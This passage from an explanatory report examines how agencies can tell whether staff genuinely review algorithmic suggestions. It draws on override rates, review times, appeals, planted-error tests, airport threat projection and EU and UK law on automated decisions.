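Cho and colleagues counted only everyday and clinical terms, so they may have missed other edits by the four clinicians, such as correcting a dose or inserting "not".

The agency can learn more from the share of drafts sent untouched if it also knows how many drafts needed no correction. Suppose caseworkers sent 92% of drafts untouched, and an audit of a random sample finds that 80% of all drafts needed no correction. Then at least 12% of all drafts went out with an uncorrected error, by the same arithmetic as the bound on agreement rates. The real figure could be higher, because caseworkers may have edited some faulty drafts without fixing the errors, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did.

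Staff who know that managers count untouched drafts can easily avoid the count by changing "Dear Sir" to "Dear Mr Khan". The count would be harder to avoid if the agency treated a draft as untouched whenever its outcome, facts and reasons stayed the same. The polished housing letter would then also count as untouched, like the one the caseworker signed without changing a word.

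## What do override rates and review times in an organisation's records show?

Most offices that use decision suggestions keep some record of how staff handle them. The software may log who opened a file, how long it stayed open, whether the final decision matched the suggestion and what reason the reviewer typed. Appeals add a record of decisions later reversed. An agency can study these records without running an experiment. But they rarely include the reviewer's judgment before seeing the suggestion or a reference answer, so careful and careless offices can produce the same figures.

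### Override rates in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, the system suggested a profile, and the counsellor could change it. About a third of people got the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes. Counsellors overrode the system in 0.58% of all cases, according to the official figure cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska). Only about half of the counsellors had ever changed a profile. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) reports that almost a third of offices made no changes in the first six months.

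An accurate system could produce the same figure without excessive reliance by staff, but this one would have had to be right more than 99% of the time. If it was right less often, the lower bound on accepted errors implies that staff accepted some wrong profiles. Such accuracy is hard to believe, because Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the system used unreliable data and misapplied its statistical model.

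Counsellors also had reasons to leave a profile alone even when they doubted it. They had to type a justification to change one, and they saw an on-screen warning that the system registered every change, which the ministry could then inspect. They also had little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor on average, and interviews that December averaged 5.2 minutes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor.

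A 2019 survey gives some idea of how much disagreement the override rate missed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one employee in each of 190 offices what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Nine per cent said they never corrected it, 24% mostly didn't, 9% did about half the time, 40% mostly did and 18% always did. The answers are self-reported, and corrections had probably become more common since 2014. Even so, a third of respondents usually signed profiles they disagreed with. Training them to be more sceptical would have done little good, because they had already noticed a possible problem. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, likewise found that policy, organisation, professional role and technology all affected how well staff could oversee it.

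The override rate could also make counsellors look more passive than they were. The system's questions had fixed answers, and the counsellor decided which one fitted what the person had said. Homelessness was not among the 22 listed obstacles to finding work, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" when she thought the real obstacle was the lack of an address. A counsellor who knew roughly how the scoring worked could choose answers that led to the profile she wanted, and the log would then show her agreeing with the system. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff working around the algorithm without openly correcting it. An agency whose reviewers also enter the data should therefore check how often they change an answer after seeing the suggestion.

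### Review times at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PXDX checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim didn't match, the system marked it for denial and a doctor signed the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without seeing patient records, and one said 50 denials took ten seconds.

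A very short review time can have an innocent explanation. Suppose a caseworker spends two hours reading 50 files and then signs all 50 decisions in ten seconds. If the software times only the signing, it will record 0.2 seconds per case. A colleague may also have checked the evidence beforehand, or the decision may depend on a single date that is quick to check. The EDPS points out that the time needed depends on the task, since confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether it shows an offence.

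At Cigna, the number of denials makes these explanations hard to accept. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if she had spent eight hours a day on them for 40 days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. This calculation doesn't depend on what the software timed, so an agency can use it even if its logs are poor. The former executive who developed PXDX also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

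Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. It later gave ProPublica four examples of what it considered errors or omissions, but did not dispute the 1.2-second figure in any of them. According to ProPublica, these concerned the difference between denying care and denying payment, whether doctors had incentives to deny claims, who benefited from the savings, and how many claims went through PXDX.

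The review times are strong evidence that doctors did not assess the claims individually, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. The executive who developed the system maintained that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and a simple matching rule could in principle be right most of the time. Someone would have to examine the claims to find out whether the denials were correct.

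Short review times may also reflect what managers ask for. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. The EDPS describes a similar emphasis on volume in Robodebt, a 2016–2019 Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Performance targets put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them. An agency that finds hurried approvals should check its targets before blaming the reviewers.

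### Opened files and written reasons

If a reviewer approves a suggestion without opening the file, she cannot have checked it against evidence that appears only there. But she may have learned the relevant facts elsewhere, by interviewing the client, reading a paper copy or seeing the documents on the approval screen. An opened file is weaker evidence that she checked the suggestion than an unopened file is that she didn't, because she can open a file without reading it. Records of which documents she opened are more useful than a record that she opened the file, particularly if one of the documents contradicts the suggestion.

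Written reasons can show that a reviewer considered something the system did not. If she writes that a payment the system counted as income was a one-off insurance settlement, she has probably read the file. Identical reasons in hundreds of cases can look like rubber-stamping, but they can also appear when many people fail the same test and the agency's lawyers have approved standard wording. Detailed reasons may also be weak evidence that a reviewer read the file if a language model wrote them.

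The Polish system required counsellors to give reasons only when they changed a profile. A rule like this makes it easier to agree than to disagree, and it leaves the agency with no explanation of why counsellors kept a profile, though those are the decisions it most needs to check.

### Why reversals on appeal mislead

Unlike the other records, appeals seem to show whether a decision was right, because someone reviews the case and judges the decision. But few people appeal, and those who do are unlikely to be typical.

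Suppose two offices each refuse 1,000 applications, and an appeal panel always decides correctly. The North office serves people who know their rights. The East office makes twice as many mistakes as the North, but its clients find it harder to tell a wrong refusal from a right one.

| | North | East |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 200 |
| Share of wrong refusals appealed | 30% | 10% |
| Share of right refusals appealed | 2% | 5% |
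| Appeals | 48 | 60 |
| Refusals reversed | 30 | 20 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 62.5% | 33.3% |

East looks better whether the agency counts reversals or calculates the reversal rate, although it wrongly refuses twice as many people.

In a letter to Cigna, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a congressional committee, noted that members of the company's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded. Rodgers wrote that if these figures were at all illustrative of Cigna's commercial plans, PXDX was making people pay for care that their insurance should have covered. Without assumptions about the people who did not appeal, the figures give only a very wide range for how many of all the refusals would have been reversed:

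- lowest share = share appealed × share of appeals that succeed = 20% × 80% = 16%
- highest share = lowest share + share not appealed = 16% + 80% = 96%

For PXDX, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. If 80% of those appeals succeeded, the share of all denials that would be overturned on appeal could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. The two groups of appellants probably differ too, because someone waiting for treatment has a stronger reason to appeal than someone who has already had a test and owes a few hundred dollars.

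The result of an appeal can also depend on who hears it. ProPublica describes a physician whom Cigna refused to reimburse for his own $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because the patient had no previous record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer then found that the test was medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The refusal would have looked correct if only internal appeals had been counted.

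A reversal rate can be high even if the first reviewers decided correctly on the evidence they had, because people may send new evidence with their appeals. A rate of zero may mean that nobody could appeal. Poland's profiling system, for example, had no procedure for challenging a profile.

### Averages hide where the review happens

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, from the regulator's 2026 study of automated recruitment in the UK, shows how managers can review some candidates carefully and others hardly at all. Employers generally said that managers looked at candidates' scores and chose whom to take forward, so a person made each decision. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom. In its case study, a system labels candidates green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review all of them, but concentrates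 on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers that this manager has rubber-stamped the rejections.

Suppose such a manager has 100 candidates and spends six minutes on each of 20 green ones, two minutes on each of 30 amber ones and three seconds on each of 50 red ones. Her average of about 1 minute 50 seconds per candidate doesn't show how much her review times differ between the three groups. If she also turns down eight green candidates and takes no red ones forward, she has overridden 8 of the 70 green and red suggestions, or 11%. That rate could be mistaken for a sign of independent judgment, even though she had no chance of noticing a good candidate with a mistaken red score.

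The ICO argues that human involvement has to cover every candidate. A firm with only a few places to fill has a sensible reason to read the best-scoring applications first, but this does not help the lowest-scoring applicants. An agency can look for this problem by reporting review times and overrides separately for each kind of suggestion.

Review time should usually rise with the length and difficulty of the file. If a third of their files are of each length, the two caseworkers in the table both average six minutes per file.

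| Length of file | Caseworker D | Caseworker E |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 20 pages | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 60 pages | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |

E's times are consistent with reading more when there is more to read. D may be following a routine that has little to do with the files' contents, or she may be reading a summary that is always two pages long. Comparing review times for files of the same length, with and without conflicting evidence, would help distinguish these possibilities.

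Overrides should also be more common where the system is known to be weak. In the earlier example of 1,000 benefit applicants, the system was wrong about 40 of the 200 self-employed applicants and only 10 of the other 800. A reviewer who overrides 5% of suggestions in both groups does not seem to be taking this difference into account. But overriding 20% of the suggestions for self-employed applicants isn't necessarily better, because a reviewer may know that the system is weak there without knowing which suggestions are wrong. If she picks the 40 at random, she will on average correct 8 errors and reject 32 correct suggestions.

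Comparing overrides across groups of clients can also reveal unequal treatment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova cite research which found that, in Kentucky bail decisions, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones.

Differences between caseworkers are easiest to interpret if the office assigns cases at random. Otherwise, a high override rate may mean that a caseworker gets harder cases. Suppose each caseworker receives 400 random cases and the average override rate is 5%. If they all had the same underlying rate, chance alone would put most of them between about 3% and 7%. One who overrides 1% and another who overrides 12% are therefore probably applying different standards. The second is not necessarily more careful, because she might be rejecting correct suggestions.

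### When the system changes

When an agency introduces or changes a system, it can check whether decisions change with the suggestions. Suppose an update raises the share of suggestions to refuse from 20% to 30%, while the applicants stay much the same. If actual refusals rise from 19% to 28%, they have risen nine-tenths as much as the suggested refusals. This could be an improvement, since the update may have made the system more accurate, but it would be hard to argue that the suggestions have little influence.

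De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied such a change at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. The system labelled some of the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

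After the score was introduced, staff began investigating different families, but the share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many as its resources allowed. The average alone could therefore misleadingly suggest that staff ignored the score. Among cases that met the system's criteria for the mandatory label, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%. The rise began in the month of the launch, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in policy or in the kinds of calls that would explain it.

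### Wrong scores as an accidental test

The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong information into some of the scores. For example, database queries sometimes returned zero for families that had a relevant history. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate what each score should have been and compare it with the one staff saw. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those that staff had to investigate.

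| What staff saw | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | all cases with the label | 66% |
| Mandatory label | too low for the label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | higher than shown | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | same as or lower than shown | about 30% |

When a middling score should have been higher, staff investigated about twice as often as when it was correct. If they had followed the score blindly, the two rates would have been the same. Staff were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have had the mandatory label, whatever score was displayed. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, with a clear effect only among the highest scores.

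They may not have noticed the fault. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they might have judged a child to be in danger without giving the score much thought. Either way, information missing from the score affected their decisions, which is what an agency would hope for from human review.

The correct score is only a better estimate of risk, and nobody knows how many of the children were in danger. The outcomes of investigations offer some support for the staff's choices. Among the investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others. There is no such outcome for families whom staff decided not to investigate. Some records had also changed after the call, so the recalculated score may have included information that was not available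 at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this affected the scores less than the fault did.

The result may not apply to every office. The Allegheny staff had learned to make the decision before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who had always worked with it would do as well. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, by contrast, people were less likely to correct the worst recommendations, and Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) adds that they tended to make smaller corrections when they did. It suggests that the reviewer's expertise and access to the system's inputs, both of which the Allegheny staff had, may affect the outcome.

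Other agencies could study their own systems' faults in the same way. An agency that discovers its system has given wrong suggestions should keep the suggestions that staff saw, recalculate them, and compare staff's decisions with both versions before correcting the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar study of Maryland courts, where people had made mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly lenient than one that was mistakenly severe.

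### Inferences that need no reference answer

An agency can sometimes establish that no real review took place, even without knowing which decisions were right. If a reviewer had ten seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to read, and nobody else had checked it, she could not have assessed it properly. The agency can also establish that suggestions influence decisions if the two change at the same time and it can rule out other explanations. If reviewers treat cases with the same suggestion differently depending on relevant facts that the system missed, they are not simply copying the suggestion.

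Large differences between reviewers' override rates can show that some decisions are wrong. The two caseworkers who override 1% and 12% of randomly assigned cases would have disagreed on at least 11% of cases if both had decided the same large set. If each case has a right yes-or-no answer, one of them would have been wrong each time they disagreed. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 11%, apart from sampling error. The override rates don't show how those errors are divided between the two, but if the system is right 99% of the time, the caseworker who overrides more made most of them.

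## How can an agency test whether its reviewers catch errors?

Ordinary records rarely show how many wrong suggestions reviewers let through, so an agency has to run a test to find out. The EDPS calls human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A checklist confirming that reviewers have had training and are allowed to override the system doesn't show whether they catch mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective, as the EU's AI Act requires.

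An agency could use any of four tests.

| Test | What the agency does | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gives reviewers some suggestions that it has deliberately made wrong | Share of those errors that reviewers catch |
| Random withholding | Hides the suggestion in a random share of cases | How much suggestions change decisions |
| Blind second decision | Asks another official to decide a sample without seeing the suggestion or the first decision | Share of the system's natural errors that reviewers accept, once a panel settles the disagreements |
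| Re-decided approvals | Re-examines a random sample of approved cases | Share of approvals that are wrong |

### Planting wrong suggestions

The agency starts with files in which the right answer is clear. Someone outside the unit changes the suggestion to a wrong one, for example by counting a one-off payment as regular income. A second person confirms that the new suggestion is wrong and that the file contains the evidence a reviewer would need to notice the error. The agency then puts these files into the ordinary queues at random times, records what reviewers decide, and stops the test decisions from taking effect.

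Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors. Their catch rate, which is 100% minus the wrong acceptance rate, is 75%. The 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 84%, so the unit might miss anywhere from about one in six such errors to more than one in three. The agency should also measure the same reviewers' wrong override rate, because reviewers who expect a test might reject everything.

Planting errors lets an agency test reviewers with few cases. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, an agency would have to re-decide about 1,200 cases to find 60 natural errors, or 1,200 hours of work at an hour per case. By chance, it might find anywhere from 45 to 75. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, the agency would need about 6,000 cases.

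### Hiding the suggestion at random

In random withholding, the system produces a suggestion for every case, but a random draw determines whether the reviewer sees it. The agency then takes cases where the system made the same suggestion and compares the decisions reviewers made when they saw it with those they made when they didn't.

Suppose the system suggests refusing 1,000 applications and the agency hides 100 of those suggestions. Caseworkers refuse 60% of the applications when they can't see the suggestion and 90% when they can. Seeing the suggestion therefore raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

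The agency can make this comparison without knowing the correct answers, but it would have to establish them for both groups to learn whether the extra refusals were right. To measure the effect of wrong suggestions, it also needs many more hidden cases. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, 100 hidden suggestions would include only about five wrong ones.

The software should choose which cases appear without a suggestion, because caseworkers might prefer to work without help on easy files. It should also remove indirect clues to the suggestion, such as a queue sorted by risk score. Reviewers will still notice that the suggestion is missing and may read those files more carefully. The test therefore measures the difference between working with suggestions and working without them, which could be larger than the effect of the suggested answer itself.

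If the system is more accurate than the caseworkers, withholding its suggestions also means worse decisions, on average, for the claimants affected. That is a good reason to keep the share of cases where suggestions are withheld small.

### A second official who decides blind

For a blind second decision, the agency draws a random sample of decided cases and removes the suggestion, the first decision and any notes that reveal either. Another official then decides each case from the file.

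Counting how often the first reviewer and the second official disagree can make rubber-stamping look like good work. Suppose the second official is right 90% of the time, the system is right 95% of the time, and all errors are independent. In yes-or-no cases, a first reviewer who ignores the system and is also right 90% of the time would agree with the second official 82% of the time, while one who accepts every suggestion unread would agree 86% of the time.

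The agency can learn more by sending a panel the cases where the second official's answer differs from the suggestion. A sample of 1,000 would include about 140 such cases. The panel would find the system wrong in 45 and the second official wrong in 95. If the first reviewers had accepted 27 of the 45 wrong suggestions, their wrong acceptance rate would be 60%, with an interval of about 45% to 73%.

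The panel has to examine only 140 files, but it never sees the five in which the second official made the same mistake as the system. There would be more such files if some were hard for both the official and the system. Since the first reviewers probably found those files hard too, the 60% is likely to be a little low.

### Re-deciding approved cases

The simplest way to test approvals is to check a random sample and count how many were wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how U.S. states do this for food stamps. Every month, each state draws a random sample of recipient households. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information to determine whether each household was eligible and for how much. A payment counts as an error if it differs from the correct amount by more than a threshold, which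 was $56 in fiscal year 2024.

An agency reviewing suggestions could copy much of this, with two changes. First, it should also sample suggestions to refuse that reviewers approved, because the food stamp sample includes only households that receive benefits and so can't reveal wrongful refusals. Second, it should count separately the mistakes that no reviewer could have seen in the file, such as income from a job the household never mentioned. The audits find these too, and they matter for the accuracy of payments, but they aren't evidence that a reviewer failed to read the file.

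If auditors find no errors in a sample, the true rate may still be above zero. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the standard formula for the highest error rate that is compatible with *k* clean cases at 95% confidence:

- highest error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), or roughly 3 / *k*

If a random sample of 300 approvals contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate among all approvals is just under 1%. If 1% of all approvals were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time.

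That result is stronger evidence that reviewers catch errors when the system is wrong more often. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers must be catching about four-fifths of its errors to keep the error rate among approvals below 1%. But if it is wrong only 0.5% of the time, a reviewer who approved everything unread would have a 22% chance of producing 300 approvals with no errors.

The agency also has to sample overrides to estimate the catch rate. Suppose a unit approves 9,600 suggestions and overrides 400. Auditors find errors in 6 of 300 sampled approvals and find that 60 of 100 sampled overrides corrected a wrong suggestion. The unit therefore accepted about 192 wrong suggestions and caught about 240, a catch rate of 56%. Auditors have to re-decide only 400 cases, but the estimate is rough because sampling error in the approvals alone would allow a catch rate from 37% to 73%.

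### Why results are firmer for a unit than for one official

If 20 caseworkers share 60 planted errors, each gets three. A caseworker who catches 75% of errors in the long run has a 42% chance of catching all three and a 1.6% chance of missing all three. Even if all 20 had that same catch rate, there would be a 27% chance that at least one missed every error. If a manager ranked staff by these results, the order would mostly reflect luck.

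A caseworker who caught 7 out of 10 planted errors would have an interval of about 40% to 89%. To measure each person as precisely as the unit, the agency would need 60 planted errors per person, or 1,200 in total. At one per person each month, that would take five years. Audits of approvals are also imprecise for individuals. If the 300 clean approvals came from 30 officials, ten each, the result for any one official would rule out only error rates above 26%.

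The interval for a unit can also be too narrow if the agency wants to generalise to other staff. When Lijo simulated 16 workers who differed in how much a tool affected them, a 95% interval that ignored which worker did which task contained the true value only 88% of the time. The agency should also plant many different errors. Giving the same three errors to all 20 caseworkers would produce 60 results but little evidence of how the unit handles other errors.

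### Fictitious threats at airports

Airport security is probably the longest-running example of planted errors. At many airports, the X-ray machine sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the baggage image a screener is checking. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the system is meant to keep screeners used to seeing threats, give them feedback that real work rarely provides, and measure how many threats they find. Many countries require it. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who score below a minimum and let them resume screening only after they pass a test.

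Screeners usually detect about 80% to 90% of the projected threats, and they detected 88% at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. This detection rate seems useful for comparing screeners, because those with higher rates also do better on a certification test. It is a less reliable estimate of how many real threats they would find.

One reason is that some of the images look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. After correcting for the extra missed threats in the sample, they found that 34% of images contained a visible flaw or an implausible situation. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and screeners interviewed beforehand mentioned a gun lying on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would not put it. The share was 8% for threats projected into bags but 65% for threats projected onto loose items in trays.

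These flaws can account for only part of an 88% score. If screeners had caught all of the unrealistic images, which made up 34% of the total, they would still have caught about 82% of the rest ((88 − 34) / (100 − 34)). But the remaining images might also be easier to spot than real threats, and some may have flaws that screeners notice without being aware of it.

The US experience also shows how a testing programme can deteriorate. Nearly 14% of airports submitted no projection results in the 2013 fiscal year, according to *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), a report for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. At some airports, new X-ray machines had software problems, so staff had turned the projections off for long periods. On some older machines, someone had to upload the results by hand. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the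 screening, had no process for checking whether every airport had reported, and had not systematically analysed the national data.

In a separate programme, the TSA tested screeners by having people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. When a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, screeners at most of them did worse than in earlier tests run by local TSA staff. Officials already suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and the contractor's first results seemed to confirm this. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that by 2019 the TSA was moving such tests from its operations arm to its inspection office to make the data more valid. According to Defense Daily, GAO had found that the inspection office's results were of good quality, while the operations arm could not ensure the quality of its own. An agency should probably have someone outside the reviewers' unit run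 its tests.

Undercover tests have given much worse results than the projected images. Good Morning America reports that government teams got weapons or explosive materials past US screeners 95% of the time in tests that became public in 2015, and that results were better but still poor two years later. The undercover teams tested the whole checkpoint, including scanners and passenger searches, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, a high score on projected images did not guarantee that a checkpoint would stop a real weapon.

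### Are planted errors easier to catch?

If an agency plants only obvious errors, such as a suggestion that treats a pensioner as a child, reviewers might catch nearly all of them and still miss a payment that the system counted twice. The best source of planted errors is therefore the system's own past mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them.

The mix of planted errors matters because some kinds are much easier to spot. Lijo planted wrong figures in short financial briefs and had an AI model, rather than a person, check the briefs against company filings. When the model checked between one and nine figures, it caught 89% of errors in which one company's figure appeared under another company's name, which left a duplicate in the brief. It caught only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

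Lijo also planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the AI that wrote the briefs made no natural errors in 140 attempts. The experiment therefore does not show whether planted errors are easier to catch, even for AI reviewers. But Lijo, citing work by Kumar and colleagues on automated code review, warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is.

An agency can compare the catch rates for planted and natural errors itself if it also finds natural errors by re-deciding cases. With 60 errors of each kind, it could detect only a large gap, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 percentage points. But if reviewers caught 75% of planted errors and 45% of natural ones, the agency would know not to rely on the 75% figure.

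### People miss more errors when errors are rare

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people search for a target that appears in, say, 2% or 50% of images. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them. They also raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there, so part of the change is a higher threshold for reporting a target. Eye-tracking shows that they also look at fewer objects in each image.

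If the same happens with casework, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves. Many experiments would also overstate how well people would catch errors in an office. Half the advice in the hotel-review experiment was wrong, for example, while a good benefits system might be wrong once in a hundred cases.

Planting too many errors can distort the result, because reviewers who see errors more often than usual might become more alert. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and the agency plants 60 more. Reviewers would then see errors almost seven times as often as usual. Planting one error per 100 cases would only double the usual rate, but the agency would need about 6,000 cases to collect 60 results. A unit of 20 people who each decide 100 cases a month would take three months to get through that many.

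Airports treat this extra alertness as a benefit, since they project fake threats onto X-ray images partly so that screeners see threats more often. If an agency plants errors permanently, the alertness becomes part of normal work, and the catch rate describes how the office usually performs. A catch rate from a single intensive test probably overstates how well reviewers will do after the test ends.

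Lijo's experiment doesn't settle how much the rarity of errors affects reviewers, and Lijo says it provides no direct evidence about people. The AI reviewer checked less when Lijo told it that errors were less common. When the stated error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews, while at 10% and above it checked every figure in every review. But its instructions stated how much it would lose by checking and by missing an error, so it may have just calculated whether checking was worthwhile. The 2% condition also contained no wrong briefs and the 5% condition only one, so the experiment could not show how often the reviewer would miss a rare error.

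A related result may matter to agencies that use AI to check other AI. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error but 30% actually did, a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. No wrong figures remained when the reviewer had the correct error rate. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that revealed it, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up such a figure.

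### When staff recognise a test

Reviewers may recognise a planted file by an old date, a familiar name or a claimant who doesn't answer the phone. The test then measures how carefully they work when they know someone is watching. The easiest tests may also be the most recognisable. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that threats projected into X-ray images of bags looked more realistic when other objects covered them or the bag was cluttered.

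Airports can also prepare and check the whole image in advance, including the bag. This avoids visible flaws but works only where screeners can't see that the real bag is different. An agency could similarly prepare complete test files for decisions that reviewers make on paper. This would be harder when a caseworker normally interviews the claimant.

After a test, the agency could show reviewers a mixture of planted and ordinary files and ask which ones they had suspected. If reviewers caught 45 of the 60 planted errors (75%), including all 20 that they had suspected, they caught 25 of the other 40, or 62.5%, which is probably a better estimate. This correction could be too large, because someone who noticed an error may decide only afterwards that it must have been a test. The ordinary files help show how often people suspect a test when there isn't one.

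### Protecting claimants and staff

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" as one option to consider in *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit. In this test, an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information, presumably to see whether the reviewer will disagree with the AI. The test is optional, but the toolkit does expect organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error rate when they test a system. If an agency settles these before it tests its reviewers, it can't choose a pass mark to suit the result.

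Neither airport screening nor the food stamp audits test officials who review suggested or drafted decisions. Airport screeners look for a physical object, and the food stamp audits measure the accuracy of the whole process, including claimants' mistakes. If a benefits office planted errors in its own system's suggestions and published the results, other agencies would have much better evidence. Chohlas-Wood simulates extra checks on food stamp cases by assuming that a reviewer corrects the errors in one part of a file half the time, or a specific error that AI has flagged 80% of the time. A planted-error test could measure those rates.

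No planted error may reach a claimant. The safest method is to use copies of closed files with the names and dates changed, and to have the software block any letter, payment or record update from a test case. Warning the reviewer after she signs is not enough, because she might be away or the letter might already have gone out. The block should work even if everyone forgets about the test. Before the first real test, the agency should approve a few test cases itself and confirm that the block works. It should also keep test cases out of its statistics and any data it uses to train the system.

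The other tests use real cases, and some will reveal wrong decisions. The agency should correct these, including any that nobody appealed. It should decide beforehand how to handle overpayments, since a household that did nothing wrong could otherwise end up with a debt just because its case was sampled.

Staff should know that tests occur, but not which files are tests. Secret testing would be hard to sustain, as the TSA's experience suggests, and staff who discovered it might reasonably stop trusting their managers. They might also treat every odd suggestion as a trick and spend time on it that other claimants need. Soon after each test, the agency should tell the reviewer whether she caught the error and where the evidence was, as airports do with projected threat images. One missed error is not enough evidence to justify disciplining her.

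## Which combination of measures would let an agency detect rubber-stamping?

An agency may have to convince a court or regulator that its reviewers actually assess the suggestions they receive. In the EU and the UK, stricter rules apply to an important decision if no person took a meaningful part in it. An agency whose staff rubber-stamp suggestions could therefore be breaking the law without knowing it.

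### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A public agency usually needs a specific law that allows such decisions and protects the people affected. Merely adding a person's signature to an automated decision does not exempt it from these rules. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes European guidelines that forbid "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight to be more than "a token gesture".

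In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber suspended drivers' accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022 without adequate human review, and that the company will appeal. The authority objected to a computer making these decisions on its own, so the case gives little guidance on how much human review is enough.

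The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) is an explanatory note to the Dutch tax administration, which had more than 100 tools for selecting cases that needed extra attention and reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them. The authority replied that it must now assess whether this intervention was meaningful. Reviewers need all the relevant information, enough training to decide, and the ability and willingness to go against the algorithm. If time pressure or an unclear system hinders them, the decision may still count as solely automated, even if they are conscientious.

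The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's version of these rules. A decision is now solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Since 5 February 2026, people subject to a significant automated decision have had the right to receive information about it, comment on it, contest it and have a person review it. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. An agency therefore has an incentive to call its review meaningful.

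Huq argues that officials who rely heavily on a system should still have to inquire into its reliability. He bases this on a general duty of inquiry that British courts trace to a 1970s dispute over grammar schools in Tameside. Even if judges accept this argument, they would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

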